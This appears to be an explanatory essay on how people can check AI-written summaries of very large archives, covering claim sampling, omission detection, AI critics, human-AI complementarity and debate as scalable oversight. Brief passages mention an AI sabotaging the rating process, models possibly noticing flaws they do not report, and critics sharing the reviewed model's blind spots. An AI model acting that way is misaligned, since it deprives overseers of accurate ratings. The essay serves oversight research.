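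Raters marked between 69% and 91% of the claims in the models' summaries as faithful, with Claude 3 Opus the most accurate. These models are long out of date, but newer models are more likely to share their kinds of error than their error rates. Half of the false claims the team analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, such as noticing that a character's behaviour throughout the book didn't fit the motive given in the summary. Raters also found it hard to cite evidence for broad claims, and one remarked that for claims about style or intent "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

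Omissions were common even in the summaries with few false claims. Raters criticised 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries for leaving out important information, and up to 85% of those by other models. Between a third and two-thirds of each model's summaries lacked key events, and some left out a crucial character. The two models that read the longest stretches of text at a time sometimes gave too much space to a book's ending.

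The team also tested whether a model could do the checking, using 723 claims, of which 69 were false. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its context, scored 58.2 out of 100 at identifying false claims on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.6 with the entire book, but only 25.9 when it received the quotations that the human raters had picked out as evidence instead. The short quotations evidently lacked context that the raters knew. Today's models are much stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a 2026 checker would do. But a person checking claims about an archive also needs context, and should open the whole file rather than read only the quoted line.

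People don't read a ministry's archive for pleasure, so it would be hard to find evaluators who already know it. Retired officials may know parts of it well, but they would be checking claims about their own conduct.

### Newer results on long summaries and cited reports

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) had 12 models summarize 100 American civil rights cases of up to about 512,000 tokens, or some 1,300 pages. It compared their summaries with existing expert summaries on a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55.3% of the checklist details in the experts' summaries. Of the checklist details it included, 66.6% matched the experts'. The other 33.4% were not necessarily errors, because a true detail that the expert left out also counts as a mismatch.

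For 10 of the 12 models, omissions were a larger problem than false claims by at least 10 points. But when a model searched the documents chunk by chunk for the checklist items, it found on average 28 points more of the experts' details than the top models' summaries contained. The summaries had therefore left out details that a model could find. Newer models have replaced the ones in this test and may well omit less. Lawsuits are also similar enough for experts to list the important items in advance, which isn't possible for an archive. Even so, 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside the list, 6.8 of them on average.

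A subtler fault in reports with citations is overstating what a real, on-topic source contains. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested AI systems' claims that a paper they had been given nearly matched a particular research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims, though the sample is small and the confidence interval runs from 38% to 100%. A rater who confirmed only that the cited paper was on the right subject would have passed all 38. The systems did better when asked to check their own claims, rejecting 21 of the 26 wrong ones and keeping 9 of the 12 correct ones.

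### How many claims to check

Checking 200 claims at 5.4 minutes each takes 18 hours. For a single important summary, a developer can have a rater check all of them, which costs about $360 at $20 an hour.

Training requires far more checking. If 2,000 comparisons each involve two summaries, checking every claim takes about 72,000 hours. That is far less than the 42 million hours needed to read 2,000 archives, but nearly three times the upper limit for the book project. Checking a sample of the claims would reduce the time, and half of them would take 36,000 hours. When Krishna and colleagues used only half of the clause judgements, the summaries came out in nearly the same order as with all of them (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order). But these ratings would cover only accuracy, so a model trained on them could raise its score by making fewer and vaguer claims.

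A developer who wants to know a model's general error rate can draw claims at random from many of its summaries. If a share p of all claims is false, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance that 300 checks find no errors is about 5%. So if 300 checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, n checks with no errors give an upper limit of roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 such checks. One error in 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

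The calculation assumes raters notice every false claim they check. If they miss half, 300 clean checks only show that the rate of false claims is below about 2%. It also assumes the claims are independent. Ten claims that all rest on one misread letter provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

A rater checking a single summary usually aims to find the errors, not just estimate how many there are. In the earlier example, where 10 of 200 claims are false, a rater who checked 10 claims would probably find nothing wrong. Checking 51 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, the rater has to check 190 for the same chance of finding it.

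A rater can't verify a claim about the whole archive, such as "no complaint led to compensation", by checking a page reference. Suppose the archive has an index of the residents' 34,000 complaints, and the rater follows up 300 at random and finds no payments. The share of complaints that led to payment is then probably below 1%, but that could still mean as many as 340 payments. The rater can therefore approve "complaints almost never led to compensation", but not the original claim.

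### Why omissions are harder to find

A rater can check a summary's accuracy one claim at a time, ideally with a page reference for each. Omissions are harder to check because the summary leaves out nearly everything in the archive, and most of that doesn't belong in 20 pages. To catch an omission, the rater has to know that a fact exists, decide that it belonged in the summary, and then notice that it is missing.

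A person who knows which fact to look for can easily check whether a summary includes it, but automatic methods have struggled to do so. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, made 80 pairs of summaries that differed only in whether they included a particular fact. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing detector they tried scored 0.64. Their own method, which changes the fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary, scored between 0.76 and 0.83. But rewording alone also affects that probability, and after an adjustment for this, a simpler version of the method scored only 0.59 to 0.62. All the models in the experiment were small. The method also requires someone to choose the fact first, which is the harder problem for an archive.

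*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) chooses the facts automatically for hospital records. The team trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays that doctors had already summarized, to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would use. The system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences from a new patient's notes and lists those that an AI-written summary doesn't cover. Two doctors reviewed the top ten on each list for 25 patients. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten as meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when a prompted model ranked the sentences.

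Hospitals have thousands of similar cases to learn from, while an archive this large may be the only one of its kind. Reports by past public inquiries could teach a model something about what matters in government records, but there are far fewer of them than hospital cases.

Lin and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-written chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions and 5 invented claims. Clinicians can recognise omissions because they know what a chart should contain and can open it to check. Raters who know nothing about an archive would probably flag more invented claims than omissions, because invented claims are the only errors they can find.

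### Planting facts in the source

One way to know which facts a summary should contain is to plant them in the source documents. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) generated collections of roughly 100,000 tokens, each made up of about 100 documents. They wrote a list of specific facts on each subtopic, such as a student recommending a particular meditation app, and then had a model write documents containing facts chosen from the list. Every fact appeared in at least five documents. The models under test had to summarise what the collection said about one subtopic and cite the documents.

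A summary scores 100 for each planted fact it fully covers, 50 for partial coverage and 0 for an omission, and the average is its coverage score. A separate score compares the documents the summary cites with the ones that contain the fact. The 2024 results are dated, but the method takes raters little time because they only have to compare a summary with a short list of facts. They spent four minutes on each summary, and their scores correlated at 0.77. GPT-4o was slightly less reliable as a rater but cost $6.90 per 200 summaries, against $325 for people.

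Later tests added distracting facts that don't help answer the question. *DRBench* (2025), which tests AI agents on business research, scores how well a report avoids them. It also limits how much an agent can submit, because otherwise agents could score well by copying out large parts of the source. The 20-page limit prevents the same kind of copying from the archive.

To use the method on the archive, a developer could add invented files to a copy of it, some important enough to belong in any summary and some trivial. A twenty-page summary has no room for 40 extra important facts, so the developer might plant four in each of ten copies and have the model summarise each copy. If the summaries include 36 of the 40 important facts, coverage of such facts is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 97%. The repeated runs take computing time but require almost no reading by people.

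A good score shows only that the model finds facts like the planted ones. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their documents never refer to each other, unlike real records, and that they told the models how many points to write. In an archive, an invented letter might also stand out because no other file mentions it. Editing a real record, for example to turn a routine refusal into an unlawful one, would be less conspicuous. Even then, the developer can plant only what someone has thought of, and nobody would think to plant the slow change in how officials worded their refusals.

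### Drawing questions and pages from the archive

Testers can also use what is already in the source. *LongSumEval* (2026) has a model write questions about a document and rank them by importance, then measures coverage as the share of questions that the summary can answer. *CoverageBench* (2026) measures coverage against lists of relevant facts for 334 topics, in collections of up to 113 million text segments. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent testers from measuring coverage once someone has listed the relevant facts.

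The least biased way to choose questions about an unread archive is to draw pages at random and write a question from each. But a good 20-page summary can't include the answers to most of them. Suppose an ideal summary would include the answers to 2%. Out of 300 questions, that is about six, and a summary with half the coverage would have about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

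Asking whether the summary mentions the issue a page belongs to works better. If each of the 34,000 complaints fills one page, 300 random pages will contain about ten of them. A rater who keeps finding complaints from displaced residents, but no mention of them in the summary, has discovered a serious omission in six hours of reading. Raters who judge a summary level by level can't see this kind of omission.

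Random pages are nearly useless for finding rare documents. If ten decisive pages lie among the million, a random sample of 3,000 pages has this chance of containing at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰ ≈ 3%

| What the rater hopes to find | Random pages read | Chance of at least one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34,000 complaints, one page each | 100 | 97% | 2 hours |
| Ten decisive pages | 3,000 | 3% | 63 hours |
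| Ten decisive pages | 67,000 | 50% | 1,400 hours |
| Ten decisive pages | 259,000 | 95% | 5,400 hours |
| Ten decisive pages, all within 20,000 pages of the minister's own files | 3,000 of those 20,000 | 80% | 63 hours |

In the last row, an archivist tells the rater that decisions of this kind went through the minister's office. This raises the chance of seeing a decisive page from 3% to 80% with the same amount of reading. If only five of the ten decisive pages are in that office's files, the chance is still 56%. The rater also has to recognise a decisive page, which may look like any other memo.

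Lawyers face a similar problem in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over its relevant documents. After a search program has sorted millions of documents, lawyers read a random sample of the ones it discarded and calculate what share were relevant. They call this share the elusion rate.

A developer can do the same with the pages that a summarising model set aside or never opened. Suppose the model treated 50,000 pages as potentially important, 8,000 of which were relevant to the summary, and discarded 950,000. A rater reads 3,000 of the discarded pages and finds six relevant ones, or 0.2%. That suggests about 1,900 relevant pages among the discards, so the model found roughly 81% of the total. Because this estimate rests on only six relevant pages, the true figure could be anywhere from about 66% to 92%. Even if the rater had found none, the discards could contain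 up to about 950 relevant pages.

In a lawsuit, the dispute determines what is relevant. Someone rating an archive summary needs the client to define relevance, for example as "anything that affected whether a resident received compensation". The elusion rate also gives every relevant page equal weight, so a model could find 99% of the relevant pages and miss the ten that decide the case.

### Weighting errors by seriousness

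One wrong word in a summary can matter more than a dozen wrong dates. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study with ten physicians, describes a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the condition was moderate. A mistake like that could lead to the wrong treatment, but a simple count of errors would give it the same weight as a misspelled name.

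Suppose two archive summaries each make 200 claims. One contains a single false claim, that the minister personally ordered the evictions, and the other gives ten wrong room numbers. Their error rates are 0.5% and 5%, but if the client decides that a false accusation is as bad as 20 small errors, the first summary is worse. That weight is a judgement that can't be calculated, and the client should set it before seeing the results. Otherwise they will be tempted to choose one that favours the summary they already like.

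Pooled scores can hide such a choice. Dou and colleagues count every detail on their checklist equally, so in a case with 20 named parties and one settlement, the parties count 20 times as much as the settlement.

Weighting also saves time. If 30 of the 200 claims assign blame, state sums of money or report decisions, a rater can check all 30 and a random 50 of the remaining 170. That takes about 7 hours instead of 18. If 4 of the 50 are false, the 170 probably contain about 14 false claims in total. The random sample is necessary because a rater can't always tell from the summary which claims are serious. The date on a routine notice may look trivial but determine whether a family met the deadline for compensation.

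### Mathematics, where a program can check the work

In some fields, nobody has to read the work to know that it is right. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. None of the withdrawn papers had such code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

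The length of a Lean proof hardly matters to the reader. The Xena post describes compiling a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's system had written in 13 million lines of code. At 50 lines a page, that would fill about a quarter of the million-page archive. Compiling it required 96 processor cores, but nobody had to follow the argument.

People still have to read the statement that the code proves. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Of the 290 OpenAI results with code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did. Lean still saves a lot of reading, because checking the statement typically takes an expert far less time than checking the proof.

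A summary can't be reduced in this way. No fixed rules determine whether a set of letters shows that "the ministry treated the complaints as a nuisance", because the claim has no exact definition and the letters may contradict one another. A proof is finished when it reaches a theorem that somebody stated beforehand, but nobody can state beforehand what a 20-page summary of an archive must include to be complete without already knowing what is in the archive.

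A program can do part of the checking within seconds, by confirming that every cited page exists, that each quotation appears word for word on the page cited for it, and that the figures add up. These checks would have caught the nonexistent web page, but not the claim that the ministry answered 4,000 complaints, which is true yet misleading.

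## Giving the rater an AI critic

An AI critic is a model that points out flaws in an output to help a rater judge it. A program can confirm that a quotation appears on the cited page, but it can't find a letter elsewhere in the archive that contradicts the quotation. An AI critic might find that letter.

Giving the rater an AI critic assumes that confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. Suppose an AI's summary of a large archive says that a ministry never replied to complaints. A rater working alone might have to search the whole archive to refute this, but if the critic finds one signed reply, the rater can confirm the error in minutes.

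For a large summary, the critic searches the archive for evidence against it. If a claim appears false, the critic names the claim and quotes the pages that conflict with it. If the summary appears to omit something, the critic quotes some of the neglected pages and estimates how many more there are like them. The rater opens the quoted pages, reads enough of the surrounding file to understand them, and accepts or rejects each objection before scoring the summary.

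Kim and colleagues' raters needed 5.4 minutes per claim. If the critic raises 20 objections and each takes that long to check, the rater spends 1.8 hours on a summary instead of 18. Collecting 2,000 comparisons would then take about 7,200 hours, well within the book project's budget. Kim and colleagues' raters had read the novel, though, and raters who don't know the archive would probably be slower.

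When the critic reports an omission, the rater still has to decide whether the missing material deserves space in 20 pages. The critic could make this easier by naming a passage that the material should replace, so that the rater compares two topics.

The rater can check only the flaws that the critic reports. Suppose 30% of summaries have a serious omission and the critic finds half of these. When it reports none, the chance of a serious omission is still about 18%, and the rater has not been pointed to any pages to check.

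### Early critics at OpenAI

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested AI critics on short texts. Raters were given a passage of about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens and listed every flaw they could find in a summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting. Those who also saw eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in only slightly more time.

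Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they put in. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. Those writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, against 73% for unassisted raters, so the critic did not simply make people complain more. Most of its critiques concerned missing content, which is encouraging for coverage, but the critic and the rater could both see the whole text, and even an unassisted rater needed at most about ten minutes for the task.

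Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model points out everything it recognises as wrong. They had a model write two answers and chose between them in two ways: by the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed, and by how serious people judged its critique of each answer to be. For summaries, the model's estimates picked better answers than its critiques did, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. The models may have detected flaws they did not put into words. A more innocent explanation is that an estimate can rely on a careless writing style without identifying any particular mistake. On addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the critiques did better than the estimates.

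Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) described CriticGPT, a code critic that OpenAI built from GPT-4 and trained with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so that raters could tell whether a critique had caught it. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than experienced programmers, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had noticed.

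CriticGPT also invented problems and raised trivial ones more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms. The team could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and adding a bonus for length when choosing among them, but did not know which balance would produce the best training data. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, though still more than people working without it.

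When the work is an archive, a critic's false alarms take up the rater's time and make the verdict less accurate. Suppose one critic raises 20 objections, of which 5 are right, and a more thorough one raises 60, of which 8 are right. The longer list takes 5.4 hours to check instead of 1.8. If the rater accepts every correct objection and a fifth of the false ones, the longer list adds three real flaws and about seven false ones to the verdict, compared with the shorter list.

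Current models are far better at finding bugs than the models in these experiments, but the experiments established that an AI critic can find flaws that paid raters miss. In recent studies, the harder problem is how raters use the critic's help.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Trained fact-checkers had already settled whether each sentence was accurate. The team built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, then took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

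The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters working with a search engine were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised accuracy across all the sentences to 89.3%.

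The team then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Only showing the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly helped. Raters who saw these were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for an unassisted group. They did better than the unassisted group when the AI's hidden verdict was correct (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

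When the AI was right, raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were the most accurate, at up to 86%. When it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than raters with no help. This was still true when raters saw the AI's confidence, were repeatedly warned that it might be mistaken, or were offered a bonus for accuracy. Showing raters two sets of AI arguments for opposite verdicts caused no over-reliance, but it did not help them overall (the next section covers debate).

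Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when each low-confidence sentence received several votes from raters who were shown quotations. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join this round. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool had improved so much that quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters from this pool everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they reported the result on, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

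An archive critic could follow this design by showing a claim beside the relevant pages without labeling the claim false. The developer would need to include some claims that the critic rates as correct, or raters would soon learn that the critic has flagged every claim they see.

### When the AI judges better than the rater

A rater who makes the final decision can make a good AI verdict worse. Let a be the share of cases where the AI is right, u the share of those cases where the rater nevertheless ends up wrong, and c the share of the AI's mistakes where the rater ends up right. The accuracy of the final decisions is

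a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if c/u is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the rater has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the rater has to be more than 99 times as likely. The mistakes that remain as the AI improves are also probably the hardest for people to see.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, found that help can make raters worse at correcting the AI. It collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. In one version of the help, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts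 and filled in the ones it was confident about.

On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 36.7% of the time. With Sonnet's candidates, their accuracy on these items fell to 20.6%. On the items that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. Overall accuracy barely changed, because raters also agreed with the models more often when the models were right. The study compared conditions without establishing that the help caused the difference, but the drop is large and similar for both methods.

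The published figures are enough to calculate the ratio c/u for these experiments and for Jain and colleagues' low-confidence sentences:

| Cases and type of help | AI alone | c/u needed to beat the AI | c/u without help | c/u with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence sentences, quotations only (Jain and colleagues) | 60.5% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Safety items, Sonnet's candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 65.3% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
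| Safety items, Gemini's partial answers (Shi and colleagues) | 63.4% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Raters with Gemini's help were slightly more accurate than Gemini alone, but they corrected fewer of its mistakes than unassisted raters did. A model trained on their ratings would therefore learn from more of Gemini's errors than one trained on unassisted ratings. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this and count the help as a success.

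Sending raters only the cases where they are likely to be better than the AI, as Jain and colleagues did, avoids much of this difficulty, but it only works if the AI's confidence shows which cases those are, and often it doesn't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined GPT-5-mini with more than 420 raters and reached 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the model alone. On the tests of deception, the model's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and raters, and on average routing by confidence was 0.3 points worse than using the AI alone or the rater alone, whichever was better. Picking the right source for every case would have raised Sonnet's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Routing by confidence also keeps raters from seeing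 the AI's confident mistakes, which may be the ones that matter most in an archive summary.

AI assistance seems to help more when the hard part is finding a passage. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students real debt-collection cases with files averaging about 55 pages. An AI assistant recommended whether each legal requirement was met and highlighted the supporting quotations and tables in the original documents. Averaged across requirements, assisted students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than unassisted students. The gains were largest on requirements that demanded extensive searching, where assisted students made up to 62% fewer errors. Worledge and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut reading time by 30% without a measured loss of quality,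 while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

The students' task was similar to checking a claim about an archive, and this study is the best evidence that a critic with page references could help. The students saw the assistant's recommendations, so showing a verdict isn't always harmful when the evidence is easy to inspect. But the law had already specified what they should look for, and the archive is about 18,000 times longer than one of their files.

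### What the rater still contributes

Raters can be worth consulting even when they are less accurate than the AI, because they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. A rater's independent judgement therefore adds information that a second model may not. The judgement is no longer independent once the rater has seen the AI's answer, so a developer should collect some ratings before showing raters any AI help. For an archive summary, raters could first judge a sample of its claims against the pages it cites, then see the pages the critic points to.

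People also decide what the summary is for. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences, and that an AI can't be expected to work out what people want in entirely new situations without asking them. If the critic finds that the summary left out the compensation decisions, the residents' lawyers can say that the omission ruins the summary, but a paid rater can say so only if the client has explained how they will use it.

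The human rater also helps protect against an AI that sabotages the rating process. People can sabotage it too, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. The rater provides little protection if they see only what the critic chose to quote.

A person doesn't have to rule on every factual objection. If tests show that the AI judges these objections better than raters do, raters' time is better spent deciding which omissions matter and checking the AI by judging a random sample of the objections without seeing its verdicts.

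### How the method fails, and how to detect it

Raters may accept every critique. Users often take fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a review of research on human oversight. Showing raters alternative answers doesn't reliably help. In Shi and colleagues' study, when Sonnet's leading answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of lying and 16% on a test about emotional conversations.

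The developer can measure whether raters check the critic's objections by mixing in false ones, such as an objection that quotes a ministry letter but omits the next page, which withdraws the letter. If raters accept half of these, they aren't reading the file. A log of which pages they opened, and for how long, will often show this earlier.

A critic may also fail to point out omissions. This is especially likely if training rewards it for objections that raters confirm, because a wrong date is much easier to confirm than a missing theme. Leike's test, in which the developer plants flaws in an output, can reveal this problem. If the critic catches 18 of 20 altered dates but only 4 of 20 deleted topics, a lack of objections from it is weak evidence that the output covers the topics it should.

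Asking people what matters before they see any critique would help catch omissions. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that people who review an AI's proposals become anchored to them. It recommends that experts write down the information they need and that the AI only check whether an output contains it. The residents' lawyers could list compensation decisions, evictions and missed deadlines in an afternoon, but they would miss anything they don't yet know about.

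The hardest failure to detect is a blind spot the critic shares with the model it reviews. If both miss the letters headed "petition", for example, the critique shown to the rater won't mention them. Xu and colleagues describe a related failure in which a model divided up a conversation for raters to check. The test was meant to show whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model's questions were about the AI's gardening advice instead.

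Planted flaws can miss this problem if the same model invents them, so a developer should have people write some of them. Planted flaws may also not resemble the summarising model's own mistakes, so the developer should compare how often the critic catches the human-written flaws with how often it catches those mistakes. Checking random pages from the archive depends on neither model, but works only for common omissions. Using a critic from another developer may help somewhat, but models from different companies also share errors, as the section on AI judges explains.

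### Critics in the collection of training ratings

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people reviewing ChatGPT's code with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time. In June 2024, OpenAI said it planned to have raters use similar models when labeling data for RLHF, and that it was "beginning the work to integrate" them.

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, second raters who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. But a developer can use a critic to make that selection when deciding which old ratings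 to check again.

Better ratings don't guarantee a better model. The direct test would be to train one model on assisted ratings and another on unassisted ones, then compare their work, but McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training, but warned that critics might introduce consistent new biases into the ratings. If a critic regularly overlooks petitions, a reward model trained on ratings made with its help will learn to overlook them too.

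## Having two AI models argue before a judge

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge that knows less than they do, and training rewards the model that convinces the judge. The judge can be a human rater, though in many experiments it is a weaker model. An AI critic working alone will mislead a rater who reads only its quotations if it quotes a damning letter but leaves out the next page, which withdraws the letter. In a debate, the opposing model has an incentive to show the judge that page.

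### How a dispute narrows to one page

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a zero-sum game. Two models see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. Neither model has to defend a lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. The debates are needed only in training. Afterwards the model answers questions directly, ideally having learned to give answers it could defend.

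Suppose the ministry paid a firm to build new homes for the displaced residents. In its summary of the archive, Model A claims that the firm knew by 1994 that the foundations were unsafe. Model B claims that the firm found out in 1996. A cites a memo of March 1994 in which the firm's engineer reports cracks. B replies that the memo is about a different estate. A then quotes the site number at the top of the memo and a page from the land register that lists the residents' estate under the same number. Finally, B says that the cracks were only in the plaster. The dispute about a million pages now depends on whether one paragraph of the memo mentions the foundations, which the judge can check by reading it.

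The judge never sees most of the arguments either side could have made. Each model attacks whichever of its opponent's points looks weakest, so the debate follows a single line of argument, and a model that drops its point and switches to another loses. A model wins by showing that one of its opponent's points is false, even if the opponent made five. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this rule unnatural and to need explicit instructions. They also wanted judges to reward a model for answering that a question can't be settled, as long as it can defend that answer against the other model. A question about an archive with missing files often can't be settled.

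A program has to confirm that each passage the debaters quote is in the archive, so that they can't fake evidence. A genuine quotation can still mislead, but the opposing debater gains by showing its context.

Two models can also debate whole summaries. Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters show the judge only small parts of long documents. Each model would write a 20-page summary and attack the worst flaw in the other's. If the debate runs to 900 words, a limit used in a later experiment, and the judge also reads four pages of the archive, the reading takes about nine minutes. Judges would read for about 290 hours to decide 2,000 debates, compared with 42 million hours for raters who read every archive. Checking the surrounding files would add to this, but debate would still take less time than any other method so far whose verdict depends on the source.

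### The complexity result and its assumptions

The theoretical case for debate comes from the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that can do only a modest amount of work (its running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the question). If a model gives this judge a single argument, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof. If an opponent may reply, a claim q stands when

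∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x such that the judge H accepts the claim whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "whatever". Irving and colleagues proved that with enough turns and perfect play, the same limited judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

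Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but the same method would work for counting the residents' complaints. Model A gives a total of 34,000 complaints for the archive and a separate count for each half. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, and B identifies a wrong one. A then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and the process repeats. Twenty halvings reduce a million pages to one. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and then read a single page, so B cannot win if A's counts are correct.

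The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about the final page and that both models play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and say that whether people are good enough judges is an empirical question. They also expect debate to work only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, the two models are about equally strong, and training finds honest strategies.

Another problem with the original theory is that the honest model might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest model needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent is allowed exponentially many. The protocols also work for AI systems that behave partly at random.

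Current models are far from perfect play. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that their accuracy drops after a couple of turns of back-and-forth reasoning. A model that handled each turn correctly 95% of the time would get through 20 turns without a mistake only 36% of the time.

### Experiments with judges who cannot see the text

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. An honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels to it, three each. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit. A debate about an archive should therefore make each model state its full claim before it quotes anything.

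The later experiments used questions about stories, mostly from QuALITY. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues had people write debates of one or two turns and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

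AI debaters did better a year later. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. GPT-4-Turbo models that could read the story argued over two possible answers for three rounds. The judges saw only the arguments, where software had marked which quotations really came from the story. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time.

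| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge who can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (from an earlier study) |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

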